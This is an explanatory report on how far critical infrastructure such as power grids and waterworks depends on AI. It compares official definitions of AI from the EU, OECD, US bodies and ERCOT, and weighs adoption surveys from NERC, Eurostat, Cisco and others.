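# How much critical infrastructure already depends on AI, and how to tell AI from conventional software

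## What runs critical infrastructure, and where could AI sit in it?

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, payments, communications and transport. Nearly all of it runs on software. Most of that software is conventional, meaning that people wrote it as explicit rules and equations. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. In its simplest working sense, "AI" means these learned components. Specialists disagree about how much essential services now depend on AI.

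*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), written for the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as "becoming essential to managing our energy grid", keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes patchier adoption. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he recalls years in which machine learning did support work such as modelling and weather forecasting while people kept direct control of critical decisions. He says "early adopters" now put AI controllers straight into operations, with a few early deployments of AI agents in places like battery, solar and wind farms. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, published in September, Lee (2026) again wrote of early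 adopters and of some operators "exploring" agents. Lee has a commercial reason to exaggerate AI adoption because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial systems, so his restraint about its extent probably deserves some weight.

The two accounts agree on the trend but describe different things. "Essential" refers to what would happen if the AI were gone, and "supporting roles" refers to its place in the system, so both can be true of the same control room.

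The official definitions of critical infrastructure are broad. A 2001 US law, still in force according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts these into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, dams, chemicals and food. Under the European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities (2022), an asset, network or system counts if it is necessary for an essential service. A European Parliament summary lists 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

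AI is not one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors in the United States. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported in August that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to add an AI sector, covering AI companies and their models, chips and data centres. Whether that industry deserves federal protection is a separate question from how much a waterworks needs AI.

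Operational technology (OT) runs the physical processes in infrastructure. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. A water company's pump controller is OT, while its payroll system is ordinary information technology (IT).

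### From a water tank to the head office

Engineers commonly draw these systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023) describes a version that runs from level 0, the equipment, to level 5, the corporate data centre. A reading from a town's water tank shows how the levels fit together.

At level 0, a sensor measures the depth of the water, say 3.1 metres. It sends the number to level 1, where a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares it with a target and sends the pump a command to speed up or slow down. The pump is an actuator, so the command returns to level 0 and the loop starts again. According to NIST, such loops take from milliseconds to minutes per cycle, and nobody approves each step.

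Level 2 is for supervision. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the latest readings from the PLC at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, shows them on an operator's screen and raises an alarm if the depth leaves its permitted range. The operator can also send the PLC a new target. At level 3, which covers a whole site or region, a database called a historian stores the readings, which engineers use to look for trends. The control room can span both levels; Santander Pelaez puts operator screens and historians at each.

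Above level 3, a buffer network marks the border between OT and IT and separates office traffic from the controllers. Level 4 is the local business network, and level 5 holds company-wide services such as email and billing. At these levels, the tank's 3.1-metre reading is one entry in a monthly report.

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists uses for AI at each level of the same stack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with partners that included the Australian, British, Canadian, Dutch, German and New Zealand cyber agencies.

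| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, breakers | Readings that serve as training data or reveal significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for spotting local anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, plant control systems, operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
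| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, engineering workstations | Predictions of when equipment will need maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Office IT, billing, company data centres | Large language models and agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data to find anomalies and threats |

The agencies describe these as established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI could be used but gives little indication of how much is already in place. Level 1 is the only level where a model's output could move equipment directly. At levels 2 and 3, models typically produce alerts or recommendations. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3, while large language models are mostly found in the business layers, perhaps working on data exported from the levels below. They recommend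 pushing data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in.

Products do not always fit the diagram. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and the agencies warn that these may need an internet connection to work, so a controller at level 1 could rely on a vendor's server outside the company. The diagram also fits some sectors better than others. A bank's service is data processing rather than a physical process at level 0, so an AI model on its business network may be central to that service.

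### The software, from rules to agents

The same tank can illustrate the main kinds of software. The simplest is a hand-written rule: if the depth falls below 2 metres, start the pump, and if it rises above 4 metres, stop it. Engineers often write such rules in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram. Anyone who can read it can work out what the pump will do at any depth. (CISA and its partners count even ladder logic as a form of AI that does not use machine learning, which gives some idea of how unsettled the definition is.)

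A feedback controller does finer work. Suppose the pump should hold the pressure in a water main at 5 bar and the sensor reads 4.6, an error *e* of 0.4 bar. The usual design, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, computes:

correction to pump speed = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

With Kp at 10 percentage points per bar, the first term immediately adds 4 points of pump speed. If the error stays at 0.4 bar for 30 seconds and Ki is 0.5 points per bar per second, the second term adds 6 more. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing and can damp an overshoot. In the basic version, an engineer chooses the three constants and they stay fixed, so the controller responds to data without learning from it.

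An optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution to a problem, can choose when to pump. Suppose the tank needs three hours of pumping in the next six, and electricity will cost 20, 12, 10, 11, 18 and 25 cents per kilowatt-hour in those hours. Engineers write the cost as an equation and add the condition that the depth must stay between 2 and 4 metres. The optimiser then picks hours two, three and four, provided the tank can last through the first hour without pumping. Its answer may surprise the engineers, even though they wrote every equation it uses. Grid operators use much larger versions to choose which power stations to run.

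Regression is the point at which software begins to learn from data. An analyst predicting tomorrow's water demand might assume a straight line, demand = a + b × temperature, and use a program to find the *a* and *b* that best match past records. The analyst chooses the form of the equation, and the program calculates its numbers from the data. If it finds 12 and 0.4, with demand in millions of litres a day, a 30-degree day should need 24 million litres. The formula will also return 28.8 million litres for a 42-degree day, without any warning that the town has never had a day that hot.

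Tree ensembles and neural networks take this further, since people no longer choose the shape of the relationship in any detail. CISA and its partners describe a fictional system meant to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A tree ensemble could do this by combining the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees into one prediction. One tree might test whether vibration exceeds some threshold and then whether the oil is hot. The fitting procedure sets both the tests and the thresholds. A neural network would pass the same readings through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and the fitting procedure would set the weights. Engineers can print out every number in either model, but few will correspond to a rule that somebody intended.

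A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that takes in and produces text. An operator could give it last week's alarm log from the pumping station and ask for a summary. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same request may produce different summaries. Any of them could include an alarm that never sounded. The nine agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

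An AI agent uses a learned model to choose actions and then carries them out. Given the same alarm log, it might look up the pump's repair history and book a crew. With its owners' permission, it might also lower the pump's target speed until the crew arrives. The agent can use the same LLM that wrote the summary, once the owners give that model the means to act.

Real installations combine these parts. In the tank example, a regression forecasts demand, an optimiser plans the pumping, a PID controller holds the pressure and a hand-written rule stops the pump before the tank overflows. Only the regression is learned, but a vendor could still describe the whole system as AI-powered. Vendors have some incentive to do so. According to Dragos, companies would adopt many of these products more slowly if they were called anything other than "AI".

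### Presence and dependence

CISA and its partners define an AI-enabled OT system as any OT system or network with at least one AI component. This is sensible for a security team, which has to find every AI component. But the definition is nearly useless for measuring reliance on AI, because a network of a thousand devices qualifies even if it contains only one forgotten model.

American officials ran into a similar problem when they tried to list critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service recounts how a national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. Inspectors could not tell from the list whether the truly critical assets were on it. Policymakers later shifted part of their focus to whether a function such as electricity supply would continue when some assets failed. The same approach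 works for AI, where dependence means how much a service would degrade if a component were missing or gave wrong outputs.

Much depends on how a component's output is used. In advisory use, the output informs a person or another program, which decides what to do. In closed-loop use, it changes equipment or a service without a person approving each action. (Control engineers use "closed loop" for any system that feeds its output back into its input, so a PID controller is a closed loop with no AI in it.) Borderline cases are common. The tank's demand forecast is advisory as long as an operator reviews the pumping schedule, or a program checks the schedule against other measurements and can overrule it. If the schedule goes straight to the pumps, the forecast is in closed-loop use, no matter how many steps separate it from the motor.

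The other consideration is the fallback, the method that takes over when the component fails or someone switches it off. Together they give four grades of dependence:

1. Present but not used in operation. A PLC arrives with an anomaly detector that nobody has switched on. Remove it and the water flows as before.
2. Advisory with a fallback. A model predicts pump failures. Without it, crews go back to servicing pumps by the calendar, which costs more and misses some faults.
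3. Closed-loop with a fallback. A neural network sets the pump speed, and a PID controller takes over if the network fails or its output leaves a permitted range.
4. No workable fallback. Nothing else can do the job in the time available with the people on hand, so the service suffers. The component may be advisory or closed-loop.

In these terms, Lee describes an industry mostly at grade 2, with early adopters moving to closed-loop use. "Essential", taken literally, means grade 4. To illustrate the stakes, Pendleton and colleagues compare a model failure at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, where "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The two examples are at different grades, because a fraud alert is only advice, while the utility failure requires an AI system in control of the equipment and a fallback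 that is missing or fails. A bank whose model blocks payments by itself would also be in closed-loop use, and a utility whose model only suggests maintenance dates would not.

Dependence on automation can also be mistaken for dependence on AI. NIST describes how the loss of a microwave link used by a power company's SCADA system could take a large generating unit offline and then cause cascading failures across the grid. This could happen without any learned component. A fair test of dependence on AI removes only the learned component and leaves the rest of the automation running.

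It is harder to judge whether a fallback would work than whether one exists on paper. NIST recommends designing OT to degrade in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. But some processes need a faster or steadier response than people can give, so their only realistic fallback is another automatic controller. Where people could take over, they need practice. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage, and Lee urges companies to ask whether they could still operate manually or with their older systems. A plant can therefore move from grade 2 or 3 to grade 4 without installing anything new, if it scraps its old controller or if the last operator who has run it manually retires.

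A fallback also needs something to trigger it. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a system reverts to non-AI methods. This works well enough when a model crashes or returns an absurd pump speed, but less well for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the data behind the model. A grade 2 failure predictor with a good fallback can gradually stop detecting worn bearings yet stay within its thresholds for months. If the maintenance crew trusts it and skips the inspections that would have caught the wear, the pump can break before the fallback is triggered.

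## Where does an ordinary algorithm end and AI begin?

Anyone assessing how much a waterworks depends on AI must first decide which of its programs are AI. Official bodies disagree even about a rule that starts a pump when the water level is at 2 metres and stops it at 4. CISA and its partners count rules written in ladder logic as "non-machine-learning-based" AI. They put some safety instrumented systems in the same class. These are separate controllers that prevent physical harm, for example by closing a valve when pressure gets too high.

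By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) do not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules people wrote. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to US federal agencies, also excludes such programs. US government guidance therefore classes ladder logic as AI for utilities but not for federal agencies.

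CISA's broad definition does little harm in the guidance itself, which concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents because they raise harder safety problems. It would matter much more in a survey, because a water company that applied it literally would report AI at every site with a programmable controller.

### The seven elements of the EU definition

The Commission was interpreting the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that attaches duties to some AI systems. It divides the Act's definition into seven elements. An AI system:

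1. is machine-based;
2. is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

The pump rule meets nearly all of these requirements. It runs on a machine and needs no human help. The Act says a system "may" adapt, so adaptation is optional. The rule's objective is to keep the tank between two levels, and an implicit objective is enough. Its output is a decision that moves water. The remaining requirement is inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition".

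To decide whether a system infers, the Commission looks mainly at how people built it. Otherwise the pump rule might seem to infer in the ordinary sense of the word, since it takes a depth of 1.9 metres and concludes that the pump should start. Under the Commission's test, a system infers if its developers used an AI technique, and the Commission recognises two families of these. One is machine learning, as in a spam filter that developers train on emails already labelled "spam" or "not spam". The other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which experts encode facts and rules and a program reasons from them. Early medical expert systems, for example, drew conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors had supplied. In paragraph 39, the Commission also places "search and optimisation methods" in this second family.

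Expert systems are hard to classify, because people wrote all of their rules too. Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" but includes knowledge-based approaches. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, points out this apparent contradiction and argues that the Commission's guidelines make it worse.

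The Commission doesn't say at what point executing instructions becomes reasoning. One possible distinction is that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, while ladder logic just executes instructions. That is clear for a pump controller with two rules, but less so for a chemical plant's controller, which may have thousands of interlocking rules and reach states that none of its programmers foresaw.

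### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission then describes four kinds of system that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition.

The most surprising exclusion, in paragraphs 42 to 45, covers aids to mathematical optimisation. It applies even to some machine learning, provided the learned model speeds up or approximates an established method while performing about as well. The Commission's examples include weather models that use machine learning to approximate cloud physics and turbulence, and a satellite communications system in which a learned model predicts network traffic and helps allocate power and bandwidth. The Commission says the satellite system is not AI, although on the working meaning used so far its model is plainly a learned component, and it may well be in closed-loop use in a communications network.

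Excluding basic data processing from the definition of AI is less controversial. The Commission's examples are databases that find everyone who bought a product last month, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that chart sales without recommending anything. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the positions with a formula, without having learned from earlier games.

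The last category on the list, in paragraphs 49 to 51, is simple prediction systems, such as a program that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast or a shop's sales forecast based on a mean. The Commission acknowledges that such systems may technically count as machine learning but excludes them "due to [their] performance" if a basic statistical rule could match that performance.

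Performance is an odd test of whether software is AI. Suppose a water company tries three forecasts of daily demand. On a typical day, last week's average misses by 2 million litres, a linear regression on temperature by 1.2 million and a neural network by 1.1 million. If regression is a "basic" rule, it is unclear whether the remaining 0.1 million litres makes the neural network AI. A badly trained network that misses by 2 million litres would do no better than the average, so on a literal reading it would not count as AI, even though it would be no easier to understand and the company would have more reason to worry about it.

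Three of the Commission's examples are forecasts of demand. The Commission does not count the shop's average or the satellite operator's learned traffic forecast as AI, but in paragraph 55 it does count a learned forecast of energy consumption that draws on smart meters, weather and customers' behaviour. A grid operator's learned demand forecast closely resembles the energy example, but it also resembles the satellite example if it feeds an optimiser that schedules power stations.

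### The argument over regression

The treatment of regression has drawn the sharpest criticism. Paragraph 42 mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of established optimisation methods. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For the chance that a transformer will fail in the next year, it might use:

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × age))

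A fitting procedure estimates *a* and *b* from past failures. If *a* is −6 and *b* is 0.1, a 40-year-old transformer has a 12% chance of failing and a 60-year-old one has a 50% chance. Banks and insurers use the same method to assess people's credit risk and price life and health insurance.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, responded to the draft guidelines in February 2025 with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. ICCL argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it helps with optimisation, so logistic regression used to decide who is eligible for public benefits would still be AI. It bases this on the Commission's own distinction between improving a system's computational performance and adjusting the model that makes its decisions.

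ICCL also finds a conflict with recital 12, which says that an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL reads this as requiring only one of the three. But the Commission says that the excluded optimisation models can infer without going beyond basic data processing. One sign of this, it says, is that a method has been "used in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL calls that reasoning "bizarre", since a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers.

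The best argument for the Commission's position is one Data Protection Report suggests, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand, rather than at well-established methods. Statisticians know how regression goes wrong, and a reviewer can read every coefficient. If every fitted line counted as AI, the label would cover a huge amount of routine office work and be of little use to regulators.

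This is a reasonable argument for exempting regression, though ICCL's reading of the text is still stronger. The argument is weaker for the satellite system, where the machine learning may be quite new and only the method it imitates is old. A familiar method can also do damage in an unfamiliar use. The Commission kept the disputed wording when it adopted the guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

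### Definitions from the OECD, Washington and Texas

The EU took much of the wording of its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which revised its own definition in 2023. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces both definitions back to OECD work from 2019 and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. It finds that the shared wording has made definitions more consistent between countries but has also spread its ambiguities.

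The OECD interprets nearly the same wording much more broadly than the Commission does. Its *What is AI?* describes "no clear red line but a continuum" and says the definition includes simple systems as well as complex ones, with no exception for old or basic methods. Its examples of systems with explicit objectives include simple classifiers, planning algorithms and programs that solve combinatorial problems, which involve choosing the best combination from many possibilities.

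The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022) chapter defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Under the definition's second sentence, AI systems also perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The pump rule fits the first sentence easily but fits the second less well, because it reads the depth of the tank without building a model. CISA and its partners adopt this definition, so their inclusion of ladder logic seems to depend on a loose reading of the second sentence.

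The White House memo, issued by the Executive Office of the President, starts from a different statute, a 2019 defence act, and adds instructions for interpreting it. The memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", but it also says that no system is too simple to qualify, however few parameters it has and however little data went into it. A two-number regression therefore counts as AI if the numbers came from data, which is almost the reverse of how the Commission's guidelines treat simple predictors.

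Engineers in the field tend to use the terms differently. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, uses "AI" for any technique that lets machines imitate human intelligence, and "machine learning" for the part of AI that learns from data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists linear regression as a machine-learning method and gives the example of forecasting energy demand from temperature and time of day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners put regression under "traditional statistical modeling", which they count as AI but not as machine learning. The European Commission might not count linear regression as either.

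### Six systems compared

The table applies these definitions to six systems that a grid operator might have. Ladder logic here means a fixed rule that opens a breaker. Two systems forecast electricity demand, or "load", one with linear regression and the other with boosted trees, a tree ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The unit-commitment optimiser decides which power stations to switch on over the coming hours. The learned shortcut is a model trained on a power-flow solver's past results to quickly estimate how electricity will divide among the lines. The LLM assistant answers operators' questions about manuals and procedures.

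| System | CISA and partners | European Commission | OECD | U.S. Code | Executive Office of the President | ERCOT (machine learning only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder logic | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Linear-regression load forecast | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boosted-tree load forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit-commitment optimiser | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
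| Learned shortcut for power flow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLM assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers come from the sources, and others require interpretation. CISA and its partners name ladder logic, and ERCOT names boosted trees as a load-forecasting technique. No source names the unit-commitment optimiser. It counts as AI for CISA and its partners because they include "algorithmic calculations" among AI techniques, and for the OECD because choosing which stations to run is a combinatorial problem.

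The optimiser is the hardest case for the other definitions. Paragraph 39 of the Commission's guidelines counts optimisation methods as AI techniques, while paragraph 42 treats traditional ones as falling short of AI. Under the White House memo, the answer depends on whether an equation is a "human-defined rule". Engineers wrote all the equations, but not the schedule the optimiser produces. ERCOT's test is the easiest to apply, because it depends on whether the system learned from data. The optimiser's status would also be unclear under ERCOT's separate and much vaguer definition of AI, which is based on tasks that "usually require human intelligence".

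The learned shortcut is the row where the Commission's answer differs from all the others. ERCOT says its calculations of the cheapest safe power flows take so long that it has to limit how many situations it studies in real time, and it suggests using machine learning to speed them up. This use closely matches the Commission's description of an excluded optimisation aid. The shortcut could also affect the grid if it missed an overloaded line and nobody ran the full calculation.

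An operator with the ladder logic, the regression, the optimiser and the shortcut could truthfully report four AI systems to CISA, yet reasonably argue to the Commission that it had none. Utilities will give both kinds of answer to any survey about their use of AI that doesn't define the term.

### When a technique becomes routine

People also tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, which computer scientists call the "AI effect". The OECD's example is optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text. It still uses textbook AI methods, but the public no longer thinks of it as AI. Chess programs are another example. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system that reasoned about future moves. The Commission's definition of AI excludes a chess program that works on much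 the same principle.

The Commission comes close to making this habit official by treating long use as a sign that a method is basic. This makes dependence on AI harder to measure. According to CISA and its partners, critical infrastructure engineers have used machine learning and statistical modelling for many years. Control room staff may think of a learned model that has run since before they arrived as "the load forecast", and mention only the new chatbot when someone asks about AI. Yet they probably depend more on the old model, because they have had years to build their routines around it and let the alternatives fall out of use.

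Labels can also change for political reasons. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order keeps the existing statutory definition for now, so a regression model that legally counted as AI before the order is now officially called super intelligence. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI". Outside government, the new term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which does not describe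 load-forecasting models.

### Properties that can be checked

An engineer can describe all six systems usefully without settling what AI is. The most basic question is whether any part of a system was learned from data, meaning that someone ran a fitting procedure on a dataset. The answer is yes or no, and the supplier should know it. The two load forecasts, the power-flow shortcut and the LLM are learned. The ladder logic and the optimiser are not, although the optimiser may take a learned forecast as input.

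For that reason it is best to ask of each component separately whether it is AI. The White House memo likewise applies its requirements to the functions that use or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. Official definitions help less here than they might, because *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* finds plenty of definitions of an AI system but few clear ones of an AI model, the part inside it. Even single components can be borderline. Some PID controllers, for example, set their own three constants after a short test of the pump, which is a very modest form of fitting to data.

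Many learned models stay fixed once they are installed, but others keep learning. The OECD explains that this makes assurance much harder because a test at the time of installation may no longer apply after the system adapts. The owner would need assurance about every future version, under all the data it might encounter. A model's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it changes after deployment. A company may refit a simple regression every night, while an LLM's weights stay the same for months until the vendor replaces them. Engineers with access to the installed model can check for changes by comparing it on two dates.

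How far people can inspect the component is more a matter of degree. A reviewer can read a breaker rule or a regression with three inputs and work out what it will do. ERCOT describes a single decision tree as easy to interpret, but a boosted model may contain hundreds of them. Engineers can read the optimiser's equations and check that a schedule obeys them. Neural networks and LLMs are the hardest to inspect. Some tools estimate which inputs mattered most to a prediction, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT. A practical test is to give an engineer the documentation and some unfamiliar inputs, and see whether they can predict roughly what the component will do.

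Finally, an inspector has to find out whether the component acts without a person's approval. CISA and its partners urge caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The Commission observes that a recommendation becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. The same model file could advise operators at one utility and run in closed-loop control at another, so the inspector would have to trace its output to the equipment to tell which.

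## What do surveys and official registers say about how much AI is in use?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grids of the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. In November 2024 it published a survey of the grid industry's use of AI. Respondents scored various uses from 0 to 5. Load forecasting had the highest average score, 2.83, and writing switching orders (the step-by-step instructions for disconnecting and reconnecting equipment) had the lowest, 1.08. NERC also found that 38% of respondents were using AI to predict events.

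The survey received only 47 responses, so 38% is about 18 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the companies most interested in AI may have been the most likely to reply. The averages are also hard to interpret. If ten respondents had given switching orders a 5 and everyone else a 0, the average would have been 1.06, about the same as if nearly everyone had given a 1. A similar average could therefore reflect a few enthusiasts or an industry that had barely started.

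The ranking is probably more reliable than the scores, because grid operators elsewhere described a similar order. AEMO's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* records a September 2024 meeting of six operators, from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas. Most were exploring machine learning for forecasting, while AI that helps operators make decisions was still only a potential use. Both sources are now two years old, so AI use may have changed considerably since then.

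In NERC's interviews, some staff did not know that their wind forecasting tool used AI, and others thought a tool used AI when it didn't. These errors can cancel out in a survey's total and still leave many individual answers wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 utilities use AI to forecast wind, but 15 of those don't know it, and 10 of the other 40 wrongly believe they use it too. A survey would report 55%, close to the true 60%, even though a quarter of the answers were wrong. An inspector who relied on those answers to find the AI tools would miss 15 utilities that have one and include 10 that don't.

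### Official business statistics

Government statisticians survey far more companies than NERC did, but they ask about AI in more general terms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. An article on the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, breaks the 2025 results down by sector:

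| Sector | Companies using AI, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Information and communication | Over 60% |
| Professional and scientific | 40% |
| Electricity and utilities | 34% |
| All sectors surveyed | 20.0% |
| Construction; transport and storage; accommodation and food | Generally below 12% |

Utilities are therefore well above average and transport is well below it. But the sectors are broad. "Information and communication", for example, includes both telephone companies and software developers, and the developers probably account for much of the 60%. It is also unclear from the portal whether "electricity and utilities" includes waterworks.

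Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if the company uses at least one technology on a list. AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)* gives one version of the list: text analysis, speech recognition, language generation, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, automation of workflows or help with decisions, and machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones. The 2025 results also include generating images, video or audio. A waterworks that forecasts demand with a learned model would count under machine learning, and one whose only AI is a chatbot that drafts replies to customers would count under language generation. A neural network that sets pump speeds has no obvious category, though its owner could probably fit it into one.

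Across all sectors, the most common uses of AI in 2025 were in office work. The Brussels Times lists analysing text (11.8% of companies), generating images and other media (9.5%), generating language (8.8%) and turning speech into text (7.2%). Utilities may differ, but the 34% of them that use AI could easily include many that use it only for office work.

Eurostat also gives every company the same weight. In a country with 99 small power producers and one grid operator, the official figure would be 1% if only the grid operator used AI, even though nearly everyone's electricity passes through that operator. It would be 99% if every producer used a chatbot and the grid operator used no AI.

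Eurostat's 2024 survey leaves out four of the eleven sectors in the EU's directive on critical entities: banking, financial market infrastructure, health and public administration. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, which reproduces Eurostat's notes on the survey, lists the industries covered. The survey also excludes the smallest waterworks, because it covers only enterprises with at least 10 people.

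Among the companies that Eurostat covers, larger ones are much more likely to use AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the business association Eurochambres, finds that small and medium-sized companies lag behind larger ones in AI use in every country studied. If the same is true of utilities, the share of customers served by a company with some AI is higher than 34%.

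Newer national figures suggest that the 2025 results are already out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), released on November 26, reports that the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55%. Among companies with at least 100 employees, it was 83%. Finland was already one of the EU's heaviest users of AI, at 37.8% in 2025, so its level is a poor guide to the rest of Europe, but the speed of the change is more informative. Much of the increase probably comes from tools like chatbots, which an office can start using in an afternoon, because a power company's control room is unlikely to change that much in a year.

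Statistics Finland also asked separately about data analytics, and 51% of companies said they did some. A utility that has fitted regressions to its demand records for 20 years might report them as data analytics rather than AI. The official figures could therefore overstate how much AI matters to operations, because they include chatbots, and also miss some of the older models that operators rely on most.

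### Surveys paid for by vendors

The highest figures for industry come from companies that sell to it. Cisco makes networking equipment, and Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) covers more than 1,000 decision-makers at firms with annual revenue above $100 million, in 19 countries. They chose the statement that best described their company's stage of AI adoption in industrial operations:

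- exploring or piloting: 14%
- early deployment in select areas: 25%
- broad deployment across multiple sites: 41%
- mature, scaled deployment: 20%

Cisco adds the last two answers together and reports that 61% are "actively deploying AI at scale". The four answers sum to 100%, so none of the total is left for companies without AI. Those companies either did not take part or had to describe themselves as exploring it.

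The 61% figure is also mostly about factories, and most of the respondents don't run them. According to Cisco, 44% worked in IT and 3% in OT. The largest industry was electronics and semiconductors, with 20% of the sample. Electricity transmission and distribution made up 3%, and water and wastewater 1%, or about ten people.

Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* gives separate results for more than 175 people at utilities. Their answers are almost the same, with 62% in the top two stages, far above Eurostat's 34%. Some of the difference is probably real, since Cisco surveyed only large companies and did so later. The missing "no AI" answer and the self-selected sample may explain much of the rest.

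Other parts of the Cisco reports are hard to reconcile with most companies using AI at scale. In an introductory letter, a Cisco senior vice president describes 2026 as the year when many organisations should "move from pilots to real, production-ready AI projects". Only 22% of all respondents, and 18% of those at utilities, said they were already seeing the results they wanted from AI. A company can deploy AI widely before it produces those results, but "scale" in these answers seems to describe how many sites have some AI. A maintenance model running at ten plants would qualify even if the plants would run just as well without it.

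Surveys of cybersecurity staff cover a narrower use. In July 2026, two companies that sell OT security announced the results of a survey that they sponsored and Takepoint Research conducted. Their press release, Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), gives no sample size but reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, while 7.9% had deployed it for several cybersecurity functions.

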